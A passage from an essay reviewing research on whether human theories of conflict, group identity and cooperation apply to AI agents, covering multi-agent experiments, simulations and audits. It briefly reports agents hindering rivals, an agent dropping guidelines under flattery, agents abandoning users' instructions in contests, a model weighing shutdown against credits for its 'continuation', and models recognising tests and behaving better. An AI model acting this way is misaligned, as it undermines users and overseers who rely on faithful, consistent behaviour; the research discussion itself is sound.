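A queue for cheap computing time may not separate the two views as well as it first appears to. An agent that had finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front. In four of six runs, the first agent, A, used this to help C, and it never helped B, which was next in line anyway. In some runs A reasoned that both options would earn it the same profit but that helping C would unsettle its competitors at no cost. If the payoffs really were equal, a taste for rivalry picked up from human text could plausibly explain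 the choice. But A may have miscalculated, because when helping was free, C tended to return the favour, and both finished their jobs while B did not.

### Facts that only one member knows

Incentives played a smaller role in another experiment from Anthropic, because the agents had no obvious reason to compete. Groups of four agents discussed and then voted on two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together favoured the better one.

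Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985 and found that groups of people mostly talk about what everyone already knows. Most of Anthropic's groups did badly as well. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble pooling the facts, not understanding them.

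This human-like bias is good evidence for the acquisition view because the agents have no incentive to show it, but it could also have a simpler cause that would affect any group with limited time. Suppose each agent independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. A fact that only one agent knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), because it is missed only if all four leave it out. The discussion then favours the worse option even if no agent is conforming. Psychologists have offered the same explanation for people, so agents may share both the bias and part of its cause with humans without having learned it from human text.

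Mythos 5's score also complicates the view. If agents get the bias from human text, either greater ability or later training can remove most of it, so a prediction based on how people behave may not hold for the next model.

### Threats to safety and threats to values

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, built a virtual town of 25 language-model agents and divided them into two arbitrary groups. For three simulated days, the researchers added statements about the other group to each agent's perception and memory. Some statements described the agent as feeling physically threatened, and others described it as feeling that its traditions were under threat. Psychologists call threats to safety and resources realistic, and threats to values and identity symbolic. Each run included one kind of threat, both or neither.

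Realistic and symbolic threat both made agents more hostile, but the estimated effect of realistic threat was about twice as large (0.33 against 0.16 on the scale of the statistical model). Adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference to hostile acts. Symbolic threat increased hostility almost entirely by making agents favour their own group more, while realistic threat also increased it directly.

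The threats existed only in the statements, so the agents weren't responding to a real contest. Telling an agent that it strongly feels threatened comes close to telling it how to act, so the rise in hostility isn't surprising. The relative strength of the two threats, and the way one crowded out the other, are harder to explain this way because the statements didn't mention how the threats compared or interacted.

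Abdurahman and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity as it processed threatening and harmless passages, and found distinct patterns for the two kinds of threat. They then found a pattern for hostility by comparing hostile replies with peaceful ones. Adding this pattern to the model's activity raised the hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, which was largely expected given where the pattern came from. Adding patterns taken from the threat statements raised hostility much less, but this result is more informative because it suggests that the model has learned a link between threat and aggression and isn't just matching phrases. Symbolic threat had the somewhat larger effect in this test, the reverse of what happened in the town.

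Some of the behaviour in the town matched research on humans less closely. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, although the statements continued, whereas Pruitt and Rubin's spiral implies escalation. Peaceful contact between the groups tended to come before a drop in hostility, but at Robbers Cave seven meetings ended in a food fight. The two results may not conflict, since Abdurahman and colleagues counted only contact that was already peaceful. They also didn't control which agents had peaceful contact, so something else may have made those agents calmer.

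One study used Mistral models because popular ones such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. Developers can evidently use later training to remove some of what a model learns from text. Anyone using social psychology to predict how an agent in a real product will behave therefore also needs to know about that later training.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

Researchers were writing human motives into agents before language-model agents were common. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave reinforcement-learning agents a dislike of inequality. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and took the idea from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people turn down unfair offers. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player's satisfaction is

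U = r − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the player is ahead)

where r is what the player earns. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the α part envy and the β part guilt.

Agents in a video game earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running tallies in which old rewards fade. The weights that worked best were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. If one agent's tally is 4 and the other four agents' tallies are 6, its envy penalty at that step is 5 × 2 = 10 points, when an apple is worth only 1. If its tally is 10 and the others' are 6, its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The penalties recur at every step until the tallies even out.

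The agents played two games in groups of five, and could fine one another in both. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow much as in Perolat's game, so a patch that agents pick bare never recovers. Purely selfish agents did badly at both. Guilt helped a great deal in Cleanup if enough agents had it, because an agent with guilt lost reward as soon as it picked apples while others cleaned. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest it helped much more than guilt, even when only one agent in five had it, because envious agents fined those that took too much.

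Hughes and colleagues think guilt and envy work mainly because of their timing. A learning algorithm has trouble connecting an apple picked now with a bare orchard much later, but guilt and envy penalize the agent within a few steps. To test this explanation, the researchers delayed the penalties and concluded that good timing was what made them useful.

The experiment supports the claim that a human theory can help predict what agents will do if they have the motive it describes. It doesn't show that learning agents are naturally like people, since a designer could just as easily have built in spite by rewarding agents for being ahead. The designers also had to learn which motive suited which game, and they might not have been able to predict from the theory alone that envy would be useless in Cleanup.

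Later researchers tried other human practices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites work on agents that learn norms from public punishment, and on agents that become more cooperative by giving gifts. Leibo later co-authored Concordia (2023), a system for social simulations with language-model agents. In such a system, a designer can give an agent a motive in plain words, such as "you resent people who take more than their share". The designer chooses the motive, as in the apple games, but the model's training on human text largely determines how the agent acts on it.

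### Copying a behaviour without its cause

Many critics think language-model agents reproduce descriptions of human behaviour without having what causes it in people. Such an agent would be like an actor playing a jealous husband without being jealous. Someone who knows the script can predict the actor's lines, but not what he will do if the fire alarm goes off. Li and Tao (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a plausible performance of a role doesn't establish that an agent behaves as people would. Some critics add that an agent may be repeating published experiments from its training data. Anthropic also suspects that models have inherited the content of human history without necessarily having the disposition it produced in people.

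*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly criticises studies that mainly catalogue what agents do. Such studies can show that collusion or herding occurs, but not which rules, information or mixtures of agents are enough to produce it.

The objection is weaker against the apple games. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the cause is a loss of satisfaction when earnings are unequal, and Hughes's agents lose reward when earnings are unequal. The agents may not feel envy, but the theory's formula does not refer to any feeling.

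For language-model agents, one reply is that the cause of a behaviour need not be the same as in humans, as long as it plays the same role. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of how people absorb norms, argues that training produces a "functional equivalent" of human dispositions. It also proposes three tests of whether an agent has absorbed a norm. The agent should keep to the norm when someone tries to talk it out of it, behave consistently in unfamiliar settings, and respond differently to an appeal to a norm than to arbitrary pressure. The auditor in the medical experiment abandoned the guidelines once its instructions praised a colleague, so it seems unlikely to pass the first test.

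Another reply is that prediction is enough for many uses. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton build agents from theory-based instructions, existing data and what the model learned in training, and use them to predict behaviour in new settings. The agents are useful if their predictions are accurate, whatever mechanism produces them. Similarly, if the people in charge of a medical pipeline delete a remark about the clinician's experience and the errors stop, they don't need to know whether the agents were deferring to seniority or following a hint.

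This reply is convincing when conditions are close to those already tested, but less so when someone has to choose a remedy. Suppose a group of agents keeps overlooking facts that only one of them knows. If that is because such facts rarely come up, asking every agent to list what it knows before the discussion should solve the problem. If it is because agents give in to the majority, they could hear every fact and still vote the wrong way, and secret votes might help more. Someone who runs all the agents can try both remedies. That is much harder when the agents belong to rival companies, or when someone needs the theory to predict a future conflict.

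## The case that artificial agents lack what the theories depend on

Some researchers doubt that theories of human conflict apply to artificial agents, even those that face human incentives or have learned from human text, because the theories rely on features of people that agents don't have. An operator can do things to a software agent that nobody can do to a person, such as copy it in the middle of a task, restore it from a backup or tell it that it now works for the other side.

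Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation to have "markedly different dynamics" when the parties aren't human. Machines can exchange far more information than people, adjust to one another faster and develop languages that people struggle to read. Some learn habits that work only with a narrow range of partners. Self-driving cars that coordinated well with one another, for example, have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at junctions. Learning algorithms are also known to solve problems in ways their designers never intended, so a group of agents may settle a dispute, well or badly, in a way that no human group would.

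However, Dafoe and colleagues also expect machines to follow the principles of rational choice more closely than people do, which would make the bargaining model fit agents better than it fits people. They also point out that children cooperate differently from adults, and people in the eastern United States differently from people in some Peruvian communities. A theory that holds for all these groups already applies to players who differ in some ways, so a sceptic needs to show which of its assumptions fails for agents and what depends on that assumption.

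### Changes to the game

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) considers AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems may differ from people in how credibly they can commit themselves, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another. Clifton thinks these differences call for new concepts that build on existing research about human cooperation.

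An agent that can show others the code it will run might be able to make the binding promises that Fearon's parties can't, which would remove one cause of fighting. But it could also bind itself to a threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first, and if both do it at once they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems will race to make threats in this way. Close monitoring might help, since each side could see the other preparing to commit. It might also make things worse, because there is little point in committing to a threat that the other side can't see.

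Bargaining theories also usually take the parties' goals as given. A state can't simply decide to stop wanting a province, but a developer can change an agent's goals, and an agent may be able to change its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the same possibility and asks whether agents will let people reprogram them.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that game theory applies in principle to any player, but its developers mostly had human decision-makers in mind. They had little reason to study players that could run a copy of an opponent to see what it would do. Clifton imagines two countries that let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a disputed territory. This is a form of Powell's lottery, so the loser might still choose to fight.

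Clifton's changes mostly keep the logic of the bargaining model. They alter its numerical inputs or give the players new moves, so they are a reason to revise theories about incentives rather than drop them. Theories that explain conflict through human psychology are harder to apply to artificial agents.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that language models have inherited the content of human social history but not necessarily the disposition it produced. They can explain trust, reputation or fair dealing when asked, but don't necessarily tend to act on that knowledge unprompted. Every model Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that agreement isn't necessarily evidence.

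Acting on this was harder. In one experiment, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying entirely on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could have caught the liar, but nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

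People also fail to act on what they know, for example when they click on a fake parcel notification. But those who lose money this way usually become warier without instruction, and they stay warier in their next job. An agent that starts each job afresh can't carry a lesson over like this unless its operator passes on a record. Judging by Mythos 5's score, the disposition seems to come in degrees and newer models may have more of it, although Anthropic thinks that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence.

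*CooperBench* (2026) supports the distinction by showing that coding agents did much worse when they cooperated than a single agent did with the same total workload. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* describes a related view, that language models lack "native social behavior" and need training alongside other agents from an early stage. If that training works, agents lack these dispositions because of how developers currently build them, and the sceptics' case could weaken within a few years.

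### A self that depends on the group

Social identity theory assumes a self whose worth depends partly on the group. It is hard to say what the equivalent self would be in an artificial agent. *The Pando Problem* considers both the individual conversation and the model behind all the conversations as candidates. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) asks when two AI persons would count as identical, given that exact copies can run at the same time.

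Suppose one language model plays every boy in Tajfel's minimal-group experiment. If the self is the whole model, it belongs to both groups and has no outgroup to look down on. If the self is a single conversation, it begins moments before it learns its group and ends with the experiment, so it has little self-esteem to protect.

Giving each agent a detailed character may not supply what the theories depend on. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that a person's identity is a state that the situation activates. The same woman may think of herself as an accountant at work and as a supporter at a football match, and behave differently in each place. A persona, the written profile that tells a model whom to play, stays the same in both, so any change in behaviour is the model's improvisation.

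Agents sometimes treat another agent as an extension of themselves, but whether they do can depend on a single word. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a fictional world where each had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. They described a second agent as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the first. The descriptions were otherwise identical, and either way the second agent had a full copy of the first one's context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this earned its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork.

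Tajfel's boys also responded to a label, so sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself distinguish agents from people. But self-esteem, the theory's explanation for the boys' behavior, doesn't seem to explain why "fork" should matter so much less than "continuation", so that part of the theory probably fails for current agents. Sorting agents into categories may still change how they treat one another, but for some other reason. In that case, a remedy that relies on pride, such as giving each group something to be best at, would have little effect, whereas rewriting the instructions might work.

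### Kinship, death and inheritance

Evolutionary accounts explain loyalty within groups, and sometimes hostility between them, by what helped people's ancestors to leave descendants. Van der Dennen (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the sociobiology of conflict, sets out the central idea, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. Genes spread if their carriers help others who carry copies of the same genes. In the usual formula, natural selection favours helping a relative when

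r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is what the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related. With Hammond and Axelrod's values of 3 for B and 1 for C, the formula favours helping a full sibling (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not a first cousin (⅛ × 3 = 0.375). Two copies of one model are identical, so r is 1, and the formula seems to predict that each will make a sacrifice whenever the other gains more than it gives up.

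That prediction misapplies the theory. The formula describes which genes spread when helping leads to more offspring, but an agent that helps its copy doesn't thereby produce more copies, because the company that runs the model decides how many there will be. Kin selection therefore doesn't explain favouritism among today's agents, though a restated version could. If customers keep paying for agents that favour others from the same company, and drop those that don't, favouritism will spread without any family ties. To predict which behaviour will spread, one would need to know what developers reward and what customers buy.

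Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that death matters more than kinship. When people die, much of what they know is lost, and their children are born knowing nothing. Liu, a computer scientist at University College London, thinks that families, teaching, tradition and much of human trust exist to deal with this. Since at least the 1990s, programmers have built simulated creatures that die, but Liu doesn't count a death that somebody outside the simulation can undo. A child at a grandparent's funeral learns what death is and that the child will die too. A machine can also learn what death is, but it would be wrong to conclude that it will die too if its operator has a backup.

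To test this, Liu had simple reinforcement-learning agents watch others die after leaving records for their successors. All the observers learned the pattern about equally well. Each then chose whether to sacrifice something to provide for its own successor. Observers that would lose everything at death made this sacrifice about 95% of the time, while those that could be copied did so about 5% of the time. This fits Liu's argument, but it fits the incentive view just as well, since an agent whose skills survive anyway presumably gains nothing by making a sacrifice to preserve them.

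Liu also claims that agents that can undo their actions cannot make promises. In a trust game, the agents invested in one another about 95% of the time when moves were final, but only about 5% when players could take them back. This seems to contradict Clifton's expectation that machines may be able to commit themselves in ways people can't. But agents can still make binding deals if their operators can't undo the part that matters. For example, restoring an agent from a backup doesn't return money it has already paid to a third party.

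### One individual who remembers

Revenge requires someone to remember an injury and recognise the offender. Reputation works only on someone who keeps the same identity. The operator of an artificial agent decides what the agent remembers and can give it a new name at any time.

The standard theory of repeated games already accounts for this through w, the probability after each round that the same two players meet again and recognise each other. In Clifton's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator loses nothing. Suppose that nobody ever cooperates again with a player who has cheated them. Cheating then saves the cheat 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is w / (1 − w). Cheating is therefore the better choice when w is below ½. If operators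 rename their agents so often that w is 0.3, a cheat saves 1 and can expect to lose only about 0.43. The theory still works in this case, because it correctly implies that reputation will have little effect on players who keep changing their names.

The theory also assumes that players respond to w, the chance of another round, and language models may not. Liu ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a leading language model, which cooperated almost all the time whether w was 50% or 90%. When the model knew which round was the last, it usually defected at the end, as the theory predicts. But this effect disappeared when Liu removed the name of the game and gave the moves neutral labels. Liu thinks the model had recognised a famous game and played it in the well-known way. Liu ran each version only three times, so the results are suggestive at best.

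*An Economy of AI Agents* notes that imperfect memory can make the outcome of a game better or worse. An agent that forgets an insult may resume cooperation that a person would have ended. But an operator could also delete the records of what its own agents owe and keep the records of what others owe. And if a shared file names the agent responsible for an obstruction, a new instance that reads it could take up a quarrel it had no part in, even after a person's resentment might have faded.

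### Members who differ

At Robbers Cave, leaders emerged because some boys were better than others at what the group needed. Identical agents have no such basis for choosing a leader or dividing up work. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran, agents free to write about anything repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

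But agents that start out the same can become different. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Presumably small differences in what each found first led to larger ones later.

Agents on an open platform may be diverse from the start, because their owners give them different models and instructions. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied posts on MoltBook and found that the average subject matter stabilized quickly while individual posts remained varied. The agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. They differed from one another, as theories of group formation require, but lacked the mutual influence that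 turns individuals into a group. Hashemi and Macy did find such influence among the agents on Chirper.ai, so MoltBook may not be typical.

Differences also matter for peace between groups. Van der Dennen quotes the sociologist Edward Ross, who wrote in 1920 that a society "is sewn together by its inner conflicts". Two people on opposite sides of a religious dispute may belong to the same union, and each such tie makes a complete split less likely. If two companies each run a fleet of identical agents with identical instructions, every agent in a fleet is on the same side of every dispute, and there may be no ties between the fleets. Ross's theory would still apply to these agents, and it would predict worse splits than among people. A shared underlying model might give the two fleets one such tie, if it affected how the agents behaved.

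### Fewer conflicts or more

The differences between agents and people can make conflict less likely. According to van der Dennen, hostile attitudes result from conflict more often than they cause it, but Pruitt and Rubin hold that they can then prolong it. An agent that doesn't remember its opponents can't prolong a conflict in this way. An agent's goals are also easier to change than a person's. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents were rewriting the same program. Some runs with Mythos 5 ended in a contest for the fastest version, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. If one operator runs both agents in a dispute, it can end the dispute sooner by replacing their incompatible instructions with a single one.

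Other differences make conflict more likely or harder to stop. An agent with no reputation has less to lose by cheating. Agents also don't get tired, whereas people on strike or under siege eventually run short of food and patience. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that someone could pause a language model between one word and the next for any length of time without affecting the result. Waiting therefore puts no pressure on the agent, though its owner may get tired of paying for computing time. Even so, some agents in Anthropic's experiment gave up, while other conflicts were still unresolved after four hours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that handing decisions to agents could make conflicts faster and larger.

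Which of these effects is stronger probably depends largely on who controls the agents. A company that runs the agents on both sides can clear their memories and merge their goals. Two rival companies have no reason to do this for each other, and each may prefer an agent that never tires and can change its name.

### Substitutes for the human motive

Those who think the theories transfer can reply, as they do about behaviour learned from text, that something else in the agent may serve the same function as the human motive. There is some evidence for such substitutes. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models keep track of reputation and return favours without special training, and that they seem to do so more as their reasoning improves.

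Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend judging claims about artificial agents one capacity at a time. A system's behavior may justify describing it as if it had goals or a memory, but claims that it understands or intends something need separate evidence. An agent could therefore have a good substitute for concern about reputation but none for pride in its group.

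Perrault and Wilder explain how to look for a substitute. An agent that gives up credits to help another may care about the other agent or expect something in return. To find out which, researchers can vary whether future partners will learn of the choice. If the agent is more generous when they will, it is probably responding to reputation. Researchers can also change how they describe the other agent without changing how useful it is. If the first agent then treats it differently, it probably has some concern for the other agent itself. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the first agent may care equally about the other under both descriptions.

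GPT-5.6 Sol gave other agents' credits more weight when future partners would see its record, as though it had a reputation to protect. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own, and showing its record to future partners made little difference. Publishing each agent's record, a standard remedy among people, might therefore improve Sol's behaviour but have almost no effect on Fable's, which already left little room for improvement in this setting.

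A substitute for a human motive should also survive changes that wouldn't affect the motive itself. People who care about their reputation still care when a game has no name, so an agent that stops acting as if it cares once researchers remove the labels is probably following a script. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that researchers can generally observe and control an agent's internal state, messages and surroundings, which allows closer tests than are possible with people. Researchers could give an agent a record of being wronged, let it act, then delete the record and rerun the same situation. If the agent retaliates only when it has the record, and only against the agent that wronged it, then something in it functions as a grudge.

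Perrault and Wilder warn that such results may not carry over to other settings, since rewording a task can change a current model's behaviour dramatically. They expect later models to have more stable dispositions, because developers want agents that can work as long-term employees and deal with others whose goals conflict with their own. Developers would probably have to give such agents a lasting memory, a fixed role and a record that others can check, which are among the things sceptics say agents lack.

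## What experiments with language-model agents can show

If a language model took part in Tajfel's minimal-group experiment and gave more points to its own group, people who hold the three positions would interpret the result differently. Someone who thinks agents acquire human behaviour would probably see a habit learned from its training text. A sceptic would reply that this text includes Tajfel's article, so the model may just be repeating a famous result. Someone who explains conflict by incentives might not draw any conclusion, since the model gained nothing by its choice.

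Each of the three views also needs different evidence. The incentive view is supported if an agent demands more when its odds improve and less when they get worse, wherever it learned to bargain. The acquisition view needs behaviour that the payoffs don't explain and that also appears in situations nobody has written about. The sceptics' case is strongest when a behaviour disappears after a change that wouldn't matter to people, such as removing the name of a game. A single result rarely helps much in deciding between these views. It is more useful to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

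### How a human-looking result can mislead

A result that looks human can mislead in at least four ways. One is that the model's training data may include accounts of the original experiment. In a copy of Tajfel's experiment, a model would favour its own group whether it had learned from thousands of stories that people side with their friends or had learned how Tajfel's schoolboys behaved. The copy therefore can't show which of the two the model learned. A model that learned the general pattern should also favour its own group in an unfamiliar setting, while one that learned Tajfel's result may do so only when the setting resembles his.

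The wording can also produce the result. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, replacing "continuation" with "fork" changed how one model treated another agent. Sometimes the instructions contain the finding. In one simulation of how fake news spreads, the agents were told that people often show confirmation bias and were instructed to do the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of such simulations, reports that deleting this instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the fake news from 56% to 33%.

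A person who gives away money in an experiment goes home with less of it. A language model loses nothing by answering that it would give away $10, and the answer may only describe what a generous person would do. For a choice to involve a real loss, researchers have to take away something the agent otherwise works for. Perrault and Wilder tried this with credits that kept an agent running, though the world was fictional and the models may have detected that it was. Reinforcement-learning agents largely avoid the problem. In Leibo's apple game, an agent that fired its beam lost time it could have spent collecting apples, and the learning algorithm took that loss into account.

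Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test, even one it has never read about, and behave better than it would in real use. The auditors gave six recent models the instructions from hundreds of studies and asked what each study was about, and the models answered correctly 65% of the time. They did especially well on games about dividing money, where at least half of them recognised every study the auditors could check. Older models had recognised only 51% of a smaller pilot sample. The auditors conclude that more capable models make worse subjects, although the two samples contained different studies.

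Human participants also guess what an experiment is testing. In a 1959 report cited in the audit, the psychologist Martin Orne found an effect only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. An agent's test results are misleading when it recognises the problem more easily in the test than at work. But an agent that buys supplies for a company may also recognise a bargaining problem on the job and recall what it has read about bargaining, in which case its behaviour in the test is a fair guide to its behaviour at work.

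### Agreeing on a letter

These problems arose in a dispute over conventions, which are arbitrary habits that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models develop conventions when nobody organises them. It used the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as their partner.

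A program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see a record of its last five rounds, but was not told that it belonged to a group or that its partner kept changing. With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter. Three of the models took only about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

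Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose each letter about half the time in their first round, but by the third round M had an advantage. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters throughout that history, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. The two histories differ only in their labels, so this is also a clear case of sensitivity to wording, and testing a single agent with no history could not have revealed it.

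Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. A similar experiment with people showed the same pattern, with a threshold of about 25% of the group. Among the models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' behaviour arose spontaneously. Data leakage means that a model's training data already contained the answers to a test. They showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. They were worse at predicting that everyone would settle on one choice,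 though many did. The agents might therefore have been reproducing material about such games from their training data, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

Barrie and Törnberg argue that replacing letters with odd symbols wouldn't help, because a model would still recognise the structure, and that researchers would have to invent a game nobody had written about. The pair also object to a rule in the simulation's code that cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched after each match. This makes further matches on that name more likely whatever the model does.

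Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that the advice the models remembered would have prevented the groups from reaching agreement. When they asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player. Sticking with the first match makes sense against one player, but it can keep a group from agreeing. If A and B settle on Q, C and D settle on M, and nobody ever changes, A will fail to match C every time they meet. The groups reached agreement because agents did change. Agents also gave up an established letter when a minority kept using another, which an agent following remembered advice to "keep doing what works" would not do. They add that the list-cutting rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains only how a pair agrees.

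The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were acting out a group result they had read about, but it doesn't show where each agent's rule came from. In the game with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99% of the time after a success and switched 97% of the time after a failure. They could have learned this rule from articles about coordination games or from everyday human behaviour, or worked it out from the payoffs, which reward it. The experiment supports the theory that conventions can grow out of local attempts to coordinate, among any players that follow roughly this rule. It is weak evidence that agents have human social habits, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat the models as stand-ins for people.

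The uneven thresholds are good evidence against copying, because a model can't copy a result that nobody has published, but they are also a way in which the models differ from people. The closer a model's result is to the human one, the harder it is to rule out leakage, at least when the human result is famous. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may spoil tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When they informally asked models about their choices in that game, most models' answers described relying on published research.

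The naming game leaves out most of social life, which makes the cause of its outcome easier to identify. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) warn that richer simulations lose this advantage. If agents chat freely, the amount of text makes it hard for researchers to find what caused a group pattern. If researchers tell the agents to stay on topic and give them rules for making decisions, the simulation starts to follow the researchers' rules.

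### An audit of simulated societies

The auditors behind *The PIMMUR Principles* want more realism, at least in studies that draw conclusions about people. The name is an acronym of their six principles:

- Profile: agents should have different backgrounds.
- Interaction: agents should react to what other agents do, rather than to a summary that the researcher supplies.
- Memory: agents should carry information from one round to the next.
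- Minimal control: the instructions should not push agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: agents should not be able to work out what the study is testing.
- Realism: researchers should compare the results with data about people, and not only with a mathematical model.

The September 2026 version of the audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers. About 91% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. In the pilot, 35 of 39 papers (90%) broke at least one. Most studies met the principles of profile, interaction and memory, but only 47% met minimal control, 38% met unawareness and 36% met realism.

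These percentages are rough. Language models judged whether instructions steered the agents, and one classified 28% of the studies as free of steering while another classified 73% that way. A study can also fail on realism simply because it made no comparison with people.

The auditors also repeated five experiments with better controls, which is more informative. One tested balance theory, the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies of each other, and side with the enemy of their enemy. In the original simulation, agents saw labels showing who was whose friend, and 61% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When the auditors hid the labels and agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically noticed the problem but kept both friends. When the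 labels were visible, agents had often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Anyone who used the original simulation to predict alliances between agents would have expected too many.

Agents also followed the majority less often when they had to infer the majority view from a discussion instead of reading a tally. But one of the five findings held up. Agents that chose friends by talking to them still formed a network in which a few agents had far more friends than the rest. The auditors picked experiments that broke their principles, so the five cases can't show how often findings in general would fail.

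The auditors exempt studies that examine only how groups of machines behave. This exemption matters here because companies do run many copies of one model. Identical agents are a flaw in a simulation of a village, but they may accurately represent a fleet of coding agents. Someone who claims that a human theory holds for such a fleet can therefore ignore the principle about varied backgrounds. They still have to guard against leading instructions and tests that the agents could recognise, and they need human data for comparison.

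### Measuring one property at a time

Some researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate, doubt that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma would be informative. The game is too simple to predict how an agent will behave in real tasks, models' training data includes discussions of it, and the way it is worded affects their choices. Current agents may also cooperate because they are bad at pursuing a goal. If so, their cooperation would be falsely reassuring, because more competent agents might defect.

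These researchers propose measuring separate properties of agents instead. One is spite, or wanting others to do worse. Another is whether an agent keeps its commitments when doing so leaves it worse off. A third, impartiality, is whether an agent cooperates equally well with partners that differ only in ways irrelevant to cooperation, such as which company made them. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and how much of it a particular agent has. They can test a single property in many tasks, and such a test should be easier to hide in a task that looks like ordinary work.

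Theories of conflict often disagree about causes, so experiments that test possible causes separately would suit them. An agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be spiteful, afraid that the other will defect, or confused about the rules. A separate test for spite would help narrow down the reason.

The researchers acknowledge that the approach may depend heavily on how they define the properties. If they have missed an important one or defined it badly, earlier results might become useless. For example, two agents might both keep their promises and have no spite, yet fail to make a deal because neither trusts the other. Anyone who had measured only spite and promise-keeping would have predicted a deal. The researchers would therefore still run some simulations to check predictions based on the properties.

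### Moltbook

Even well-designed laboratory experiments are artificial. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was a chance to watch agents outside the laboratory. An owner installs the forum's instructions on an agent, whose software then wakes it at intervals to fetch a checklist from the site and follow it. This may involve reading the latest posts, commenting or writing a new post.

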